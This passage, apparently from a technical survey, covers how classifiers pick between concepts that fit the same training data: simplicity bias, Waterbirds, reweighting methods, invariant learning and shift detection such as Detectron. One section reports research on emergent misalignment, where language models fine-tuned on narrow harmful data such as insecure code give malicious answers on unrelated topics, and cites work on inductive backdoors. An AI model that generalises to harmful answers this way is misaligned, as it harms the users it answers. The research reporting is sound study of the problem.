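The members of an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained predictors, would therefore agree here, and a detector that relied on disagreement would give no warning. Two members that score the cow on sand −3.6 and −4.4 have a mutual information of about 0.002 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for a pair in which one member classifies by the animal and the other by the ground.

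### Simplicity bias in neural networks

The logistic regression gives the animal some weight, but neural networks can ignore one of the features completely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed this with data built for the purpose. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly regarded it as a strength, since it helps to explain why large networks don't just memorize their training data.

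In one of the data sets, each input was a list of 50 numbers, and any one of them was enough to predict the label. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other. The values of each other number fell into five separate regions that alternated between the classes, so predicting the label from it required four thresholds instead of one.

Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network used by replacing some of them with values from randomly drawn examples, which broke their connection to the label. Scrambling the simple number reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones left the predictions unchanged and had no visible effect on the underlying scores. In a larger version, a network still relied on one simple number and ignored 249 complex ones. But when the researchers removed the simple number, the networks learned the complex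 ones and classified perfectly.

One possible reason is that once a network has fitted the data with the simple feature, very little pushes it towards a second one. The fraction in the formula for a gradient step is the probability of the wrong label, which by then has fallen towards zero.

Shah and colleagues found the same with images. They placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly by the digit, and swapping the photographs made no difference. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

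Such a network stays confident even when every other feature contradicts the simple one. Shah and colleagues point out that methods that detect distribution shifts from a network's outputs may therefore fail.

Their data sets are artificial, and they only conjecture that the same happens widely. The networks may also learn more than their outputs show, as Kina and Petersen's X-ray classifier did. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the digits and photographs again and reports that looking only at the networks' top-ranked components shows that they generally do pick up the photograph. Either way, someone who sees only the final prediction gets no warning.

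### When ensembles help

Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles on two data sets. In the first, all the features were equally complex. Networks with different random starts relied on different features, and combining ten of them raised accuracy by about 20%. In the second, one feature was simple but predicted only 75% of the labels, while the others were complex and predicted all of them. Every network used the simple feature and made mistakes on the same inputs. Accuracy stayed at 75% with ensembles of three, five and ten.

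Even when several features predict the label equally well, independently trained networks may all learn similar rules. Lee and colleagues trained networks on inputs with three coordinates that all predicted the label, and measured how strongly each network's predictions correlated with each coordinate. The networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, as logistic regression would with three features of equal size. None came close to relying on a single coordinate, so together they covered only a small part of the rules that fit the data. An ordinary ensemble also did badly on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted every label.

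### What decides which concept a model learns

Size in the first example and complexity in the second are both forms of *availability*, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines as how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes availability from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels.

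To vary a feature's availability separately from how well it predicts the label, they generated data from two hidden features and made one of them more available, for example by multiplying its values. When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was sufficiently more available, networks relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias grew with the number of layers.

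One simple form of availability in images is size. In pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, a standard image network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They classified the birds better when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background. So the classifier is more likely to learn to recognize a cow that fills most of the frame than a distant one.

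Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which seems to contradict the logistic regression result above. But each of their features was wrong about 10% of the time, so the features conflicted in some training examples, and a linear model could learn from these how much weight to give each feature. When the features are perfectly correlated, there are no such examples, and the size of the features determines their weights.

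The amount of data also matters, but only under the same condition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression: the best rule has the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 1,000. If the ground rule is wrong for 1% of the pictures, correcting it takes about 0.08 bits per picture, so the animal rule has the shorter total description after around 11,000 pictures. If the ground rule is never wrong, it keeps the shorter total description however many pictures are added.

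The preference for simple rules also depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that networks with specially designed activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, can favor complex rules instead. The paper also describes data sets on which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail to learn from noisy examples because their simplicity bias is so strong.

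### The learning rate

Developers can change training settings more easily than the architecture. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across several architectures and data sets (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*).

Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the spurious feature first. Large training steps then make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, even on the training examples that break the pattern. Its mistakes on those examples then add heavily to the loss. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples are exceptions and the network relies only on the spurious feature. If its scores are around 1 or −1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. If the scores are around 5 or −5, the exceptions account for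 95% of the loss and about four fifths of the total gradient magnitude.

In the synthetic and semi-synthetic data sets, between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples were exceptions. When the correlation is complete, there are no exceptions, so this mechanism cannot operate. That fits the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks used only the simple feature with all three optimizers and all four activation functions they tried.

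One of their results is harder to explain this way. They built a data set in which the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, and tried 180 combinations of settings, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3. The best networks still ignored the complex features, which were always right. This may be because the simple feature was close to zero in the exceptional examples, so the networks' mistakes on them were not very confident.

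### Stress tests on retrained models

Although retraining tends to give the same concept, D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between retrained models. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

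The copies also gave different labels more often in unfamiliar settings. Two copies differed on 51% of photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same classes.

A test on language is closer to a choice between concepts. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, and then trained each version 20 separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the models on sentences in which the wording determines the answer, but a model could also use whether a profession employs mostly men or mostly women. Across the models, the correlation between gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

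These results are compatible with ensembles that agree. A random seed can change whatever the training data and the training process both leave open. Neither determines how to read a heavily pixelated picture, so the retrained copies differ. When one feature is much more available than the rest, the training process leads every copy to use the same feature, even though the data would also fit others. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator because it doesn't explore all the predictors that fit. Disagreement between retrained models is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is only weak evidence against it.

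On some problems, training doesn't strongly favor either concept, so models trained from different random seeds can learn different ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. All the models did well on held-out data similar to the training data. On strings where the rules disagreed, most models fell into two clusters, one for each rule, and a third cluster followed a cruder heuristic.

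### Language models and data with two readings

Developers usually adapt a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller data set. If the new data fit two concepts, the model's earlier training can determine which one it learns.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a toy example in which two models first received additional training on different descriptions of the values they should have. One description explained a taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and the other by pro-American values. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed that taste in cheese. Each model generalized to the value in its own description. The conversations fit both values, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the fine-tuning data alone.

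One of the two readings can also be a narrow rule and the other a general one. Language models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area, such as insecure code, sometimes give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The training data fit both "give harmful answers in this area" and "give harmful answers". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict that models would generalize this way.

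A post summarizing the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, adds that the general rule reached a lower training loss. The two rules therefore did not fit the training data equally well, whereas the animal and the ground did. An extra penalty during training could keep a model to the narrow rule, but the model went back to the general rule when training continued without the penalty. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes other cases in which models generalized broadly from narrow training data, in ways that are hard to predict from the data.

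In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one of these narrow data sets and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, they could use internal activity from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained 278 models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each on the same task. Accuracy on inputs that required generalization ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on familiar inputs had a median of 89% and was a poor guide to which models would generalize. The paper also fine-tuned seven of the original models 14 times each. Only models near the boundary between good and bad generalization varied much between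 repetitions. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model many times may therefore get the same concept each time, even if a different pretrained model would have led to another.

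## First check: do the labeled data contain counterexamples?

Retraining a model often fails to reveal a second concept, but sometimes the labeled data already rule that concept out. If a few training pictures show cows on sand with the label "cow", a rule that classifies by the ground gets them wrong. The data then favor a rule that classifies by the animal, even if ordinary training still produces a classifier that relies on the ground.

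Whether such exceptions exist determines which remedies can work. Many methods give some training examples more weight than others. If $\ell_i(C)$ is the loss of rule $C$ on example $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that example, they minimize

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(C).$$

If the correlation has no exceptions in the labeled data, two equally confident rules have the same loss on every example, so their total losses are equal however the examples are weighted. Any exceptions can be weighted heavily enough to make the wrong rule's total loss arbitrarily large.

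### The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, breaks down the 4,795 training pictures like this:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
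| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

So 240 pictures, or 5.0%, break the pattern. Lee and colleagues list the 3,498 pictures as waterbirds on water, but this can't be right, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives that figure, and it matches the table.

These exceptions are overwhelming evidence against the background rule. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, each exception multiplies the odds in favor of the bird rule by 19, and together they multiply the odds by about 10^307.

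Ordinary training makes poor use of this evidence. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but it was only 60.0% accurate on the combination of bird and background where it did worst (its *worst-group accuracy*). A large network can classify most pictures by the background and memorize the few that don't fit.

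### Making training use the exceptions

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The groups are the four cells of the table, and someone has to label every training picture with its group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales the training steps by it. This does little if the network can memorize everything, because every group's loss then approaches zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights, or stopped training early. The penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorize the smallest group, but with Group DRO the same penalty gave 84.6%. If the correlation were complete, two of the four groups would be empty. Group DRO would then balance two groups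 that both rules fit, and would probably return a background classifier.

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels for the training pictures. It trains a network briefly, collects the pictures that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on the full set with those pictures repeated many times. The first run is short because a network that has memorized the exceptions makes no mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But Liu and colleagues' figures imply that over half of the list consisted of waterbirds on water, which fit the pattern and were probably there because waterbirds are the rarer class, so a long list of mistakes doesn't prove that the correlation is incomplete. On a fully confounded set, JTT would return an empty list or a list of pictures that were hard for some other reason, and repeating those would not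 push the second network to use the bird rather than the background.

JTT still needs some group labels to choose its settings, such as the length of the first run. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. They could choose the settings with only 119 group-labeled validation pictures, but someone had to know to label the background.

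Last-layer retraining relies on the possibility that a network has learned to recognize the bird even if its output depends mostly on the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained one network on a version of Waterbirds that contained no exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. Many of the network's bird features may have come from its pretraining on ImageNet.

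Their method keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a logistic regression, fitted to a small set with equally many pictures from each group. Fully confounded training data can't supply such a set, and fitting the new layer to more of the same data would leave the choice between bird and background open. A balanced set requires new labels for cross-type pictures, and those labels would themselves resolve the ambiguity. Even with balanced data, the repair can be incomplete. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

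### Finding exceptions by blurring

In August 2026, Kumar described a way to look for exceptions after a network has fitted all the training data. The idea is that the network classifies most pictures by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorize details of the pictures that break the rule. Those details should be more fragile than the rule, so Kumar blurred each training picture enough to remove fine detail but keep coarse shapes and colors, and flagged the picture if the predicted label changed.

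This flagged about 70% of the exceptions, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Ordinary pictures still made up 293 of the 462 flagged pictures because they are so much more common.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. By these figures, exceptions rose from 5% to about 22% of the training draws. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. The method uses no group labels, even for tuning, but Kumar tested it in one run on one data set, with one amount of blur, and did not compare it directly with earlier methods.

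On a fully confounded set, the blur test would probably still flag pictures, all of them false alarms. At the same rates, it would flag around 290 of the 4,555 pictures that fit the pattern. Retraining would then give more weight to pictures that are sensitive to blur, and there would be no reason to expect it to produce a bird classifier. For Waterbirds, though, the list of flagged pictures is a good place for a person to look for exceptions. A random sample of 50 flagged pictures would contain about 18, compared with two or three in a random sample of 50 from the whole training set.

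The worst-group accuracies reported for the four methods are:

| Method | Group labels needed | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation pictures | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | validation pictures, for tuning | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation pictures, for training and tuning | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blur test | none | 57.3% | 80.8% |

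The results for ordinary training differ by more than 17 percentage points between papers, so small differences in the last column mean little. Sagawa and colleagues also got 88.0% with a much simpler method, sampling training pictures from each group equally often.

### From a complete correlation to none

Lee and colleagues tested how the number of exceptions affects these methods, using the images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determined the correct label. In the source data, they varied what they call the mix ratio, from 0, where digit and photograph always matched, to 1, where they were unrelated, as in the target data. (The mix rate, by contrast, describes the target data.)

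When the labeled data contained no exceptions, ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO scored no better than 50% on the target data. A classifier that used only the digit would also score 50%, because the digit and photograph match in half of the target pictures. DivDis scored over 75%. As the share of exceptions grew, the methods reached similar accuracies.

The comparison favors DivDis when the correlation is complete, since it also used unlabeled target pictures and one target label to choose between its two predictors. The older methods had neither, and their designers never intended them for complete correlations. The experiment therefore measures how much the extra information helps when the labeled data contain no exceptions, and shows that it helps little when they contain many.

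A few exceptions can change what a network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar pictures with correlations of 100%, 99% and 95%. They then fitted a logistic regression to each network's features, using balanced data, to measure how much the features revealed about the less available half of the picture. With 1% exceptions, the regression did almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. Without exceptions, it still did well when that half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

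### Disagreement methods on ordinary Waterbirds

Methods that look for several concepts could still be useful when the labeled data contain counterexamples, particularly if nobody has labeled the groups. Daniels and colleagues tried three of them on the unmodified Waterbirds data: ACE, DivDis and D-BAT, which trains its predictors to disagree as much as possible. ACE requires a guess at the minimum share of cross-type pictures in the target data, and they tried 10% and 50%. The table shows how well the methods recovered each concept, with standard deviations for the worst group.

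| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| ACE, at least 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, at least 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

DivDis and the better version of ACE recognized the bird about equally well, but only ACE also produced a good background classifier. That matters for detection because a person needs to see both concepts to choose between them. Neither method reached the worst-group accuracies of the reweighting methods, although those results come from other papers with different baselines.

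The three methods are at a disadvantage here because they train every predictor to reproduce the source labels, and a background classifier gets 5% of those labels wrong. Daniels and colleagues note that, judged by the other concept, these exceptions look like biased labels. They ran a second version in which one predictor learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. Worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3% for D-BAT and to 75.6% for ACE with the 50% guess, but hardly changed for DivDis, at 66.9%. However, anyone who has background labels already knows what the second concept is.

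Lee and colleagues reported much better results for DivDis on the same data, with 85.6% when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they tuned it for average accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that Daniels and colleagues reused the settings from their experiments on complete correlations. DivDis's drop of 4.6 points between the two kinds of tuning, compared with 24 for JTT, is an advantage for developers who don't know the groups.

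### Data from several environments

Counterexamples resolve the ambiguity only if the intended concept explains the labels better than the alternative does. This may not hold for chest drains, because a drain can carry information that the image of the lung lacks. Adding more data with the same proportion of drain-free cases would not change this.

Data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, can help. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain at one hospital and 40% do at another, but the appearance of the lung is equally good evidence at both. *Invariant learning*, which looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, can then reject the drain. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the source of the camel example, proposed a well-known version of this approach.

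Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out when this can succeed. In their main model, the label depends on some stable features plus noise, and the label in turn influences the spurious features, by an amount that can differ between environments. If the amount is the same everywhere, no quantity of data can identify the stable features by their stability, because the spurious ones are just as stable. If it does differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

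$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data, $k$ is how many of them are stable, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments, and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious relationship differs between them. Halving the difference quadruples the number of examples required. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement for each one, so the total stays the same. Two hospitals with very different treatment habits can therefore be more useful than ten similar ones.

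The formula also assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. If all the hospitals use the same brand of scanner for the sickest patients, differences in their use of drains won't reveal that the scanner is a spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues' general condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments to guarantee that every direction varies. That is far more than most developers have, although fewer can be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure.

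Even then, finding the stable features can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a manageable number of examples but no efficient algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and they also list conditions under which efficient methods work, for example when simple correlations reveal the unstable features. They say data sets such as Waterbirds roughly meet this condition.

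Their own Waterbirds experiment is harder to interpret. Between the settings they call low and high diversity, worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% for ordinary training and from 79% to 87% for Group DRO. But they created the high-diversity setting by removing the correlation that the environments shared, which also adds exceptions. The exceptions may explain as much of the improvement as the differences between environments do.

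They suggest that developers calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and take the difference between the highest and lowest values. If this difference is small for most features, collecting data under new conditions will usually help more than collecting more under the old ones.

Sometimes conditions change gradually and there are no natural environments to compare. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which the data were collected. In one example, a robot learns from demonstrations during which the table's color occasionally changes slightly. The method trains the network's features to be useful for the task and to keep a distribution-shift detector from finding any change over the sequence. Features that encode the table's color would reveal the change, so training discourages them. Developers commonly shuffle their data,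 but this method requires them to keep the original order.

None of this helps when the correlation is complete. If drain and disease match for every patient at every hospital, the hospitals don't differ in this respect, and there is no change over time to detect.

### A handful of exceptions

The difficult cases have some exceptions, but fewer than 240. Suppose that a training set of 10,000 cows and camels has 20 real exceptions, and that 1% of the remaining labels are wrong. The predictions of a classifier that relies on the ground will then differ from the labels on about 120 pictures, 100 of which are mislabeled. If JTT repeated each of these 120 pictures 50 times, nearly a third of the new training set would have wrong labels (5,000 of 15,880 pictures). Deleting all 120 to clean the data is also risky, because it would remove the only evidence against relying on the ground.

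The tolerance ε in Lee and colleagues' definition of a predictor that fits the data creates the same difficulty. An ε large enough to allow for 1% labeling errors also admits a ground rule that is wrong on only 0.2% of the pictures. Both concepts then count as fitting the data, even though the correlation is incomplete.

A person can often separate the two kinds of mistake by looking at the pictures. A cow on grass labeled "camel" contradicts both rules, so it is probably an error, while a cow on sand labeled "cow" contradicts only the ground rule. Here that means looking at 120 pictures, which is a small job. It is much harder when the intended feature is subtle, as in a chest X-ray, or when nobody has thought of the ground as a possible explanation.

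Even a clear picture of a cow on sand could be mislabeled if the developers wanted to sort pictures by terrain. How strongly it supports the animal rule depends on how often people mislabel unusual pictures. With random errors in 5% of the labels, three such pictures multiply the odds in favor of the animal rule by 19³, or about 6,900. But if the person labeling terrain was distracted by the animals and got half of the mismatched pictures wrong, each picture multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and three of them by about 7. That is too little to rely on if the terrain rule was much more likely to begin with, and it makes sense to proceed as if the correlation were complete.

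Finding no exceptions in a sample doesn't prove that the full set has none. If 48 pictures (1%) in a set the size of Waterbirds were exceptions, someone who checked 300 pictures at random would miss all 48 about 5% of the time.

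## What unlabeled deployment data can and cannot show

Even when the labeled pictures don't settle what "cow" means, developers often have plenty of unlabeled pictures from deployment. In an experiment for Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman used unlabeled pictures to recreate an old, probably invented story about a tank detector that had only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. They fine-tuned an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it separated the two groups perfectly. They then used it to rank 30 unlabeled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, and many of the pictures at the "tank" end of the ranking showed no tank.

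Next, they produced a second classifier that also explained the labels, but left the details of the method to a later paper. They selected the unlabeled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. The two most extreme pictures were enough to show that one classifier sorted pictures by brightness and the other by whether they contained tanks.

The unlabeled pictures helped show whether the candidate concepts lead to different labels in deployment, and which of them the original classifier follows. They could not show which concept the developers wanted. Leask and colleagues call the tank rule clearly correct, but they knew that from the story rather than from the pictures.

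### Why the intended concept stays hidden

Two teams could have the same labeled source pictures $S$ and the same unlabeled target pictures $U$, but one team uses "cow" to mean the animal and the other uses it to mean the ground. The two concepts agree on every source picture, so swapping them changes no label in $S$. It changes nothing in $U$ either, because $U$ has no labels.

Now take any procedure that uses $S$ and $U$ to guess the intended concept, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers "animal". Both teams give it the same data, so $q$ is the same for both. The answer is right with probability $q$ for the first team and $1-q$ for the second, and the average is

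$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

No procedure can beat a coin toss on average over the two teams, however much data it uses.

Outside knowledge can settle which concept the labels refer to. Most people who use the label "cow" mean the animal, and a team interested in animals may crop its pictures differently from a team interested in terrain. But using this knowledge requires an assumption about how people name or photograph things, and $S$ and $U$ can't confirm that assumption.

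The same obstacle prevents measuring a classifier's accuracy without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one labeling of the target inputs. If 100 of 1,000 target pictures are cross-type, a classifier that goes by the ground is 90% accurate for the first team and 100% accurate for the second.

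The problem comes up in their own method for estimating accuracy. The method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source pictures below it equals the error rate on the source, and then counts every target picture below the threshold as an error. The logistic regression described earlier had a confidence of 99.3% on its training pictures and 98.2% on cross-type ones. It made no source errors, so any threshold up to 99.3% qualifies. A threshold of 99% gives an estimated accuracy of 90% and a threshold of 98% gives 100%, and each estimate is correct for one of the teams.

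How strongly a feature predicts the labels doesn't show which concept was intended either. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that facial expression and superficial visual properties carried similar amounts of information about the labels in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions.

### A bound that holds for both teams

Unlabeled data can still support a statement that is true whichever concept the developers meant. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for the labeling that would make a classifier $f$ look worst while still fitting the source. They train a second classifier $g$, the *critic*, to agree with $f$ on source data and disagree with it on target data. If $\epsilon_S(f,g)$ and $\epsilon_T(f,g)$ are the shares of source and target inputs on which the two give different labels, the *disagreement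 discrepancy* is

$$\Delta(f,g) = \epsilon_T(f,g) - \epsilon_S(f,g).$$

The target error of $f$ equals its source error plus its discrepancy with the true labeling. The true labeling is unknown, but if $f$'s discrepancy with it is no larger than $f$'s discrepancy with the critic, then the target error is at most the source error plus the discrepancy with the critic.

For the ground classifier, a critic that classifies by the animal has a discrepancy of 0.1 − 0, or 10%. The source error is zero, so the target error is at most 10%, plus 8.7 percentage points to allow for chance, with 1,000 pictures from each distribution and 95% confidence. The bound holds for both teams, whose actual errors are 10% and 0%.

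Rosenfeld and Garg say that no bound is possible without assumptions. They assume that the true labeling disagrees with $f$ no more than the best critic they can find does, and they search only linear functions of the network's features or outputs. The bound almost never failed across many image benchmarks, but those benchmarks are weak evidence about complete correlations, because a network trained on data with such a correlation may not have kept the feature that the critic needs.

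### What it takes to see the concepts come apart

Cross-type inputs have to occur in the sample. If their share of the target data is $r$ (the mix rate), and the $n$ inputs are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

At a mix rate of 1%, 300 pictures have a 95% chance of including at least one cross-type picture. For a mix rate of $r$, a 95% chance requires about $3/r$ pictures, or about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%. One cross-type picture is rarely enough to recognize a pattern. A developer would need nearly 1,600 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least ten at a mix rate of 1%.

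The sample size in the formula is the number of independent inputs. Three hundred frames from one video of a cow on a beach are closer to one independent input than to 300, and the same is true of 300 X-rays from one week on a ward where every treated patient has a drain.

The features also have to encode the difference. If a network's features encode only the ground, no critic that uses them can label a cow on sand "cow" without mislabeling the training camels. The comparison will then detect nothing, even if the target set is full of cross-type pictures.

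Finally, there must be candidate rules to compare. A single classifier's labels for 1,000 pictures don't show that another rule would fit the training data equally well, so someone has to suggest the other rule or train a model that follows it.

Deployment data are sometimes as confounded as the training data. If the target set contains 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, the mix rate is zero and the two rules agree on every picture, so comparing their labels can't tell them apart. The classifier also makes no mistakes on these pictures under either rule. It may start to make mistakes when conditions change, for example when cows appear on beaches. A result of "no disagreement" therefore applies only to the batch tested, and developers have to repeat the check as new pictures arrive.

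### Reading the learned concept from the outputs

It is easier to find out which concept a classifier follows than which one it should follow, because its outputs are available. A person notes the animal and the ground in each cross-type picture, then counts how often the classifier's label matches the animal and how often it matches the ground. The person has to describe the pictures but doesn't have to decide which label is right.

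Suppose the 100 cross-type pictures are 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, and the classifier labels 48 of the cows "camel" and 47 of the camels "cow". It has followed the ground in 95 of the 100 pictures. The test needs both kinds of picture because a classifier that answers "cow" only for a cow on grass would differ from one that follows the ground only on the camels on grass.

A small number of pictures gives only a rough estimate. If the classifier's label follows the ground in 17 of 20 pictures, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 62% to 97%. A share in the middle can also be accurate, since a classifier may weigh both features and rely on whichever is clearer in each picture.

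### Detectron, step by step

Counting works only once somebody has thought of the ground as a possible rule. Ginsberg and colleagues' test for harmful shifts, Detectron, doesn't need anyone to name an alternative rule. It checks whether critics' predictions can differ from the deployed classifier's unusually often on target data.

1. **Copy the deployed classifier.** The critic, if it is a neural network, starts with the same weights.
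2. **Train the critic on both data sets.** On source pictures, it has to give the correct labels. On target pictures, it has to contradict the deployed classifier. With $m$ target pictures, each contradiction gets a weight of $1/(m+1)$. For 50 pictures, all the contradictions together have a weight of 50/51, which is less than that of a single source picture.
3. **Stop before the critic gets worse at the original task.** Training ends after a few passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy on held-back source pictures falls by more than five percentage points.
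4. **Repeat on what is left.** The pictures that the first critic contradicted are set aside, and a second critic trains on the rest, up to a total of five. The result is the share of target pictures on which at least one critic contradicted the classifier.
5. **Find out what is normal.** Ginsberg and colleagues run the same procedure 100 times on fresh source samples of the same size, and raise an alarm if the target result exceeds 95% of these runs.

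The last step is needed because a flexible critic can contradict a few pictures by memorizing them. Critics that are trained too long learn to contradict nearly everything, whether or not the data have shifted.

In an invented example for the ground classifier, the critics contradict it on at most six pictures in 95 of 100 runs on samples of 50 source pictures. A target sample of the same size contains five cross-type pictures. The critics can't easily contradict the classifier on a cow on grass, because they are trained to agree with it on many similar pictures, but no training picture prevents them from contradicting it on a cow on sand. If they contradict it on all five cross-type pictures and on three others that they memorize, the total is eight, which is above six, so the test raises an alarm. With only one cross-type picture, the total would be four, and the test would not raise an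 alarm.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, on which their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Detectron detected the shift in 37% of trials with 10 images and 83% with 50, compared with 23% and 74% for disagreement within an ordinary ensemble. The difference was much larger for tissue slides from a new hospital, where Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials with 10 images and the ensemble in 10%.

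An alarm is limited evidence of concept ambiguity because it depends on which models the test allows. Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if some set of models that all do well on the source disagree more on the target. If the allowed models are too simple to express the true rule, there may be no critic that can contradict the classifier, and the test misses the problem. If they are very flexible, even small shifts count as harmful. A critic could learn "give the opposite answer for cartoons" and contradict the classifier on every cartoon cow, although both the animal rule and the ground rule classify it as a cow. A person therefore still has to look at the contradicted pictures.

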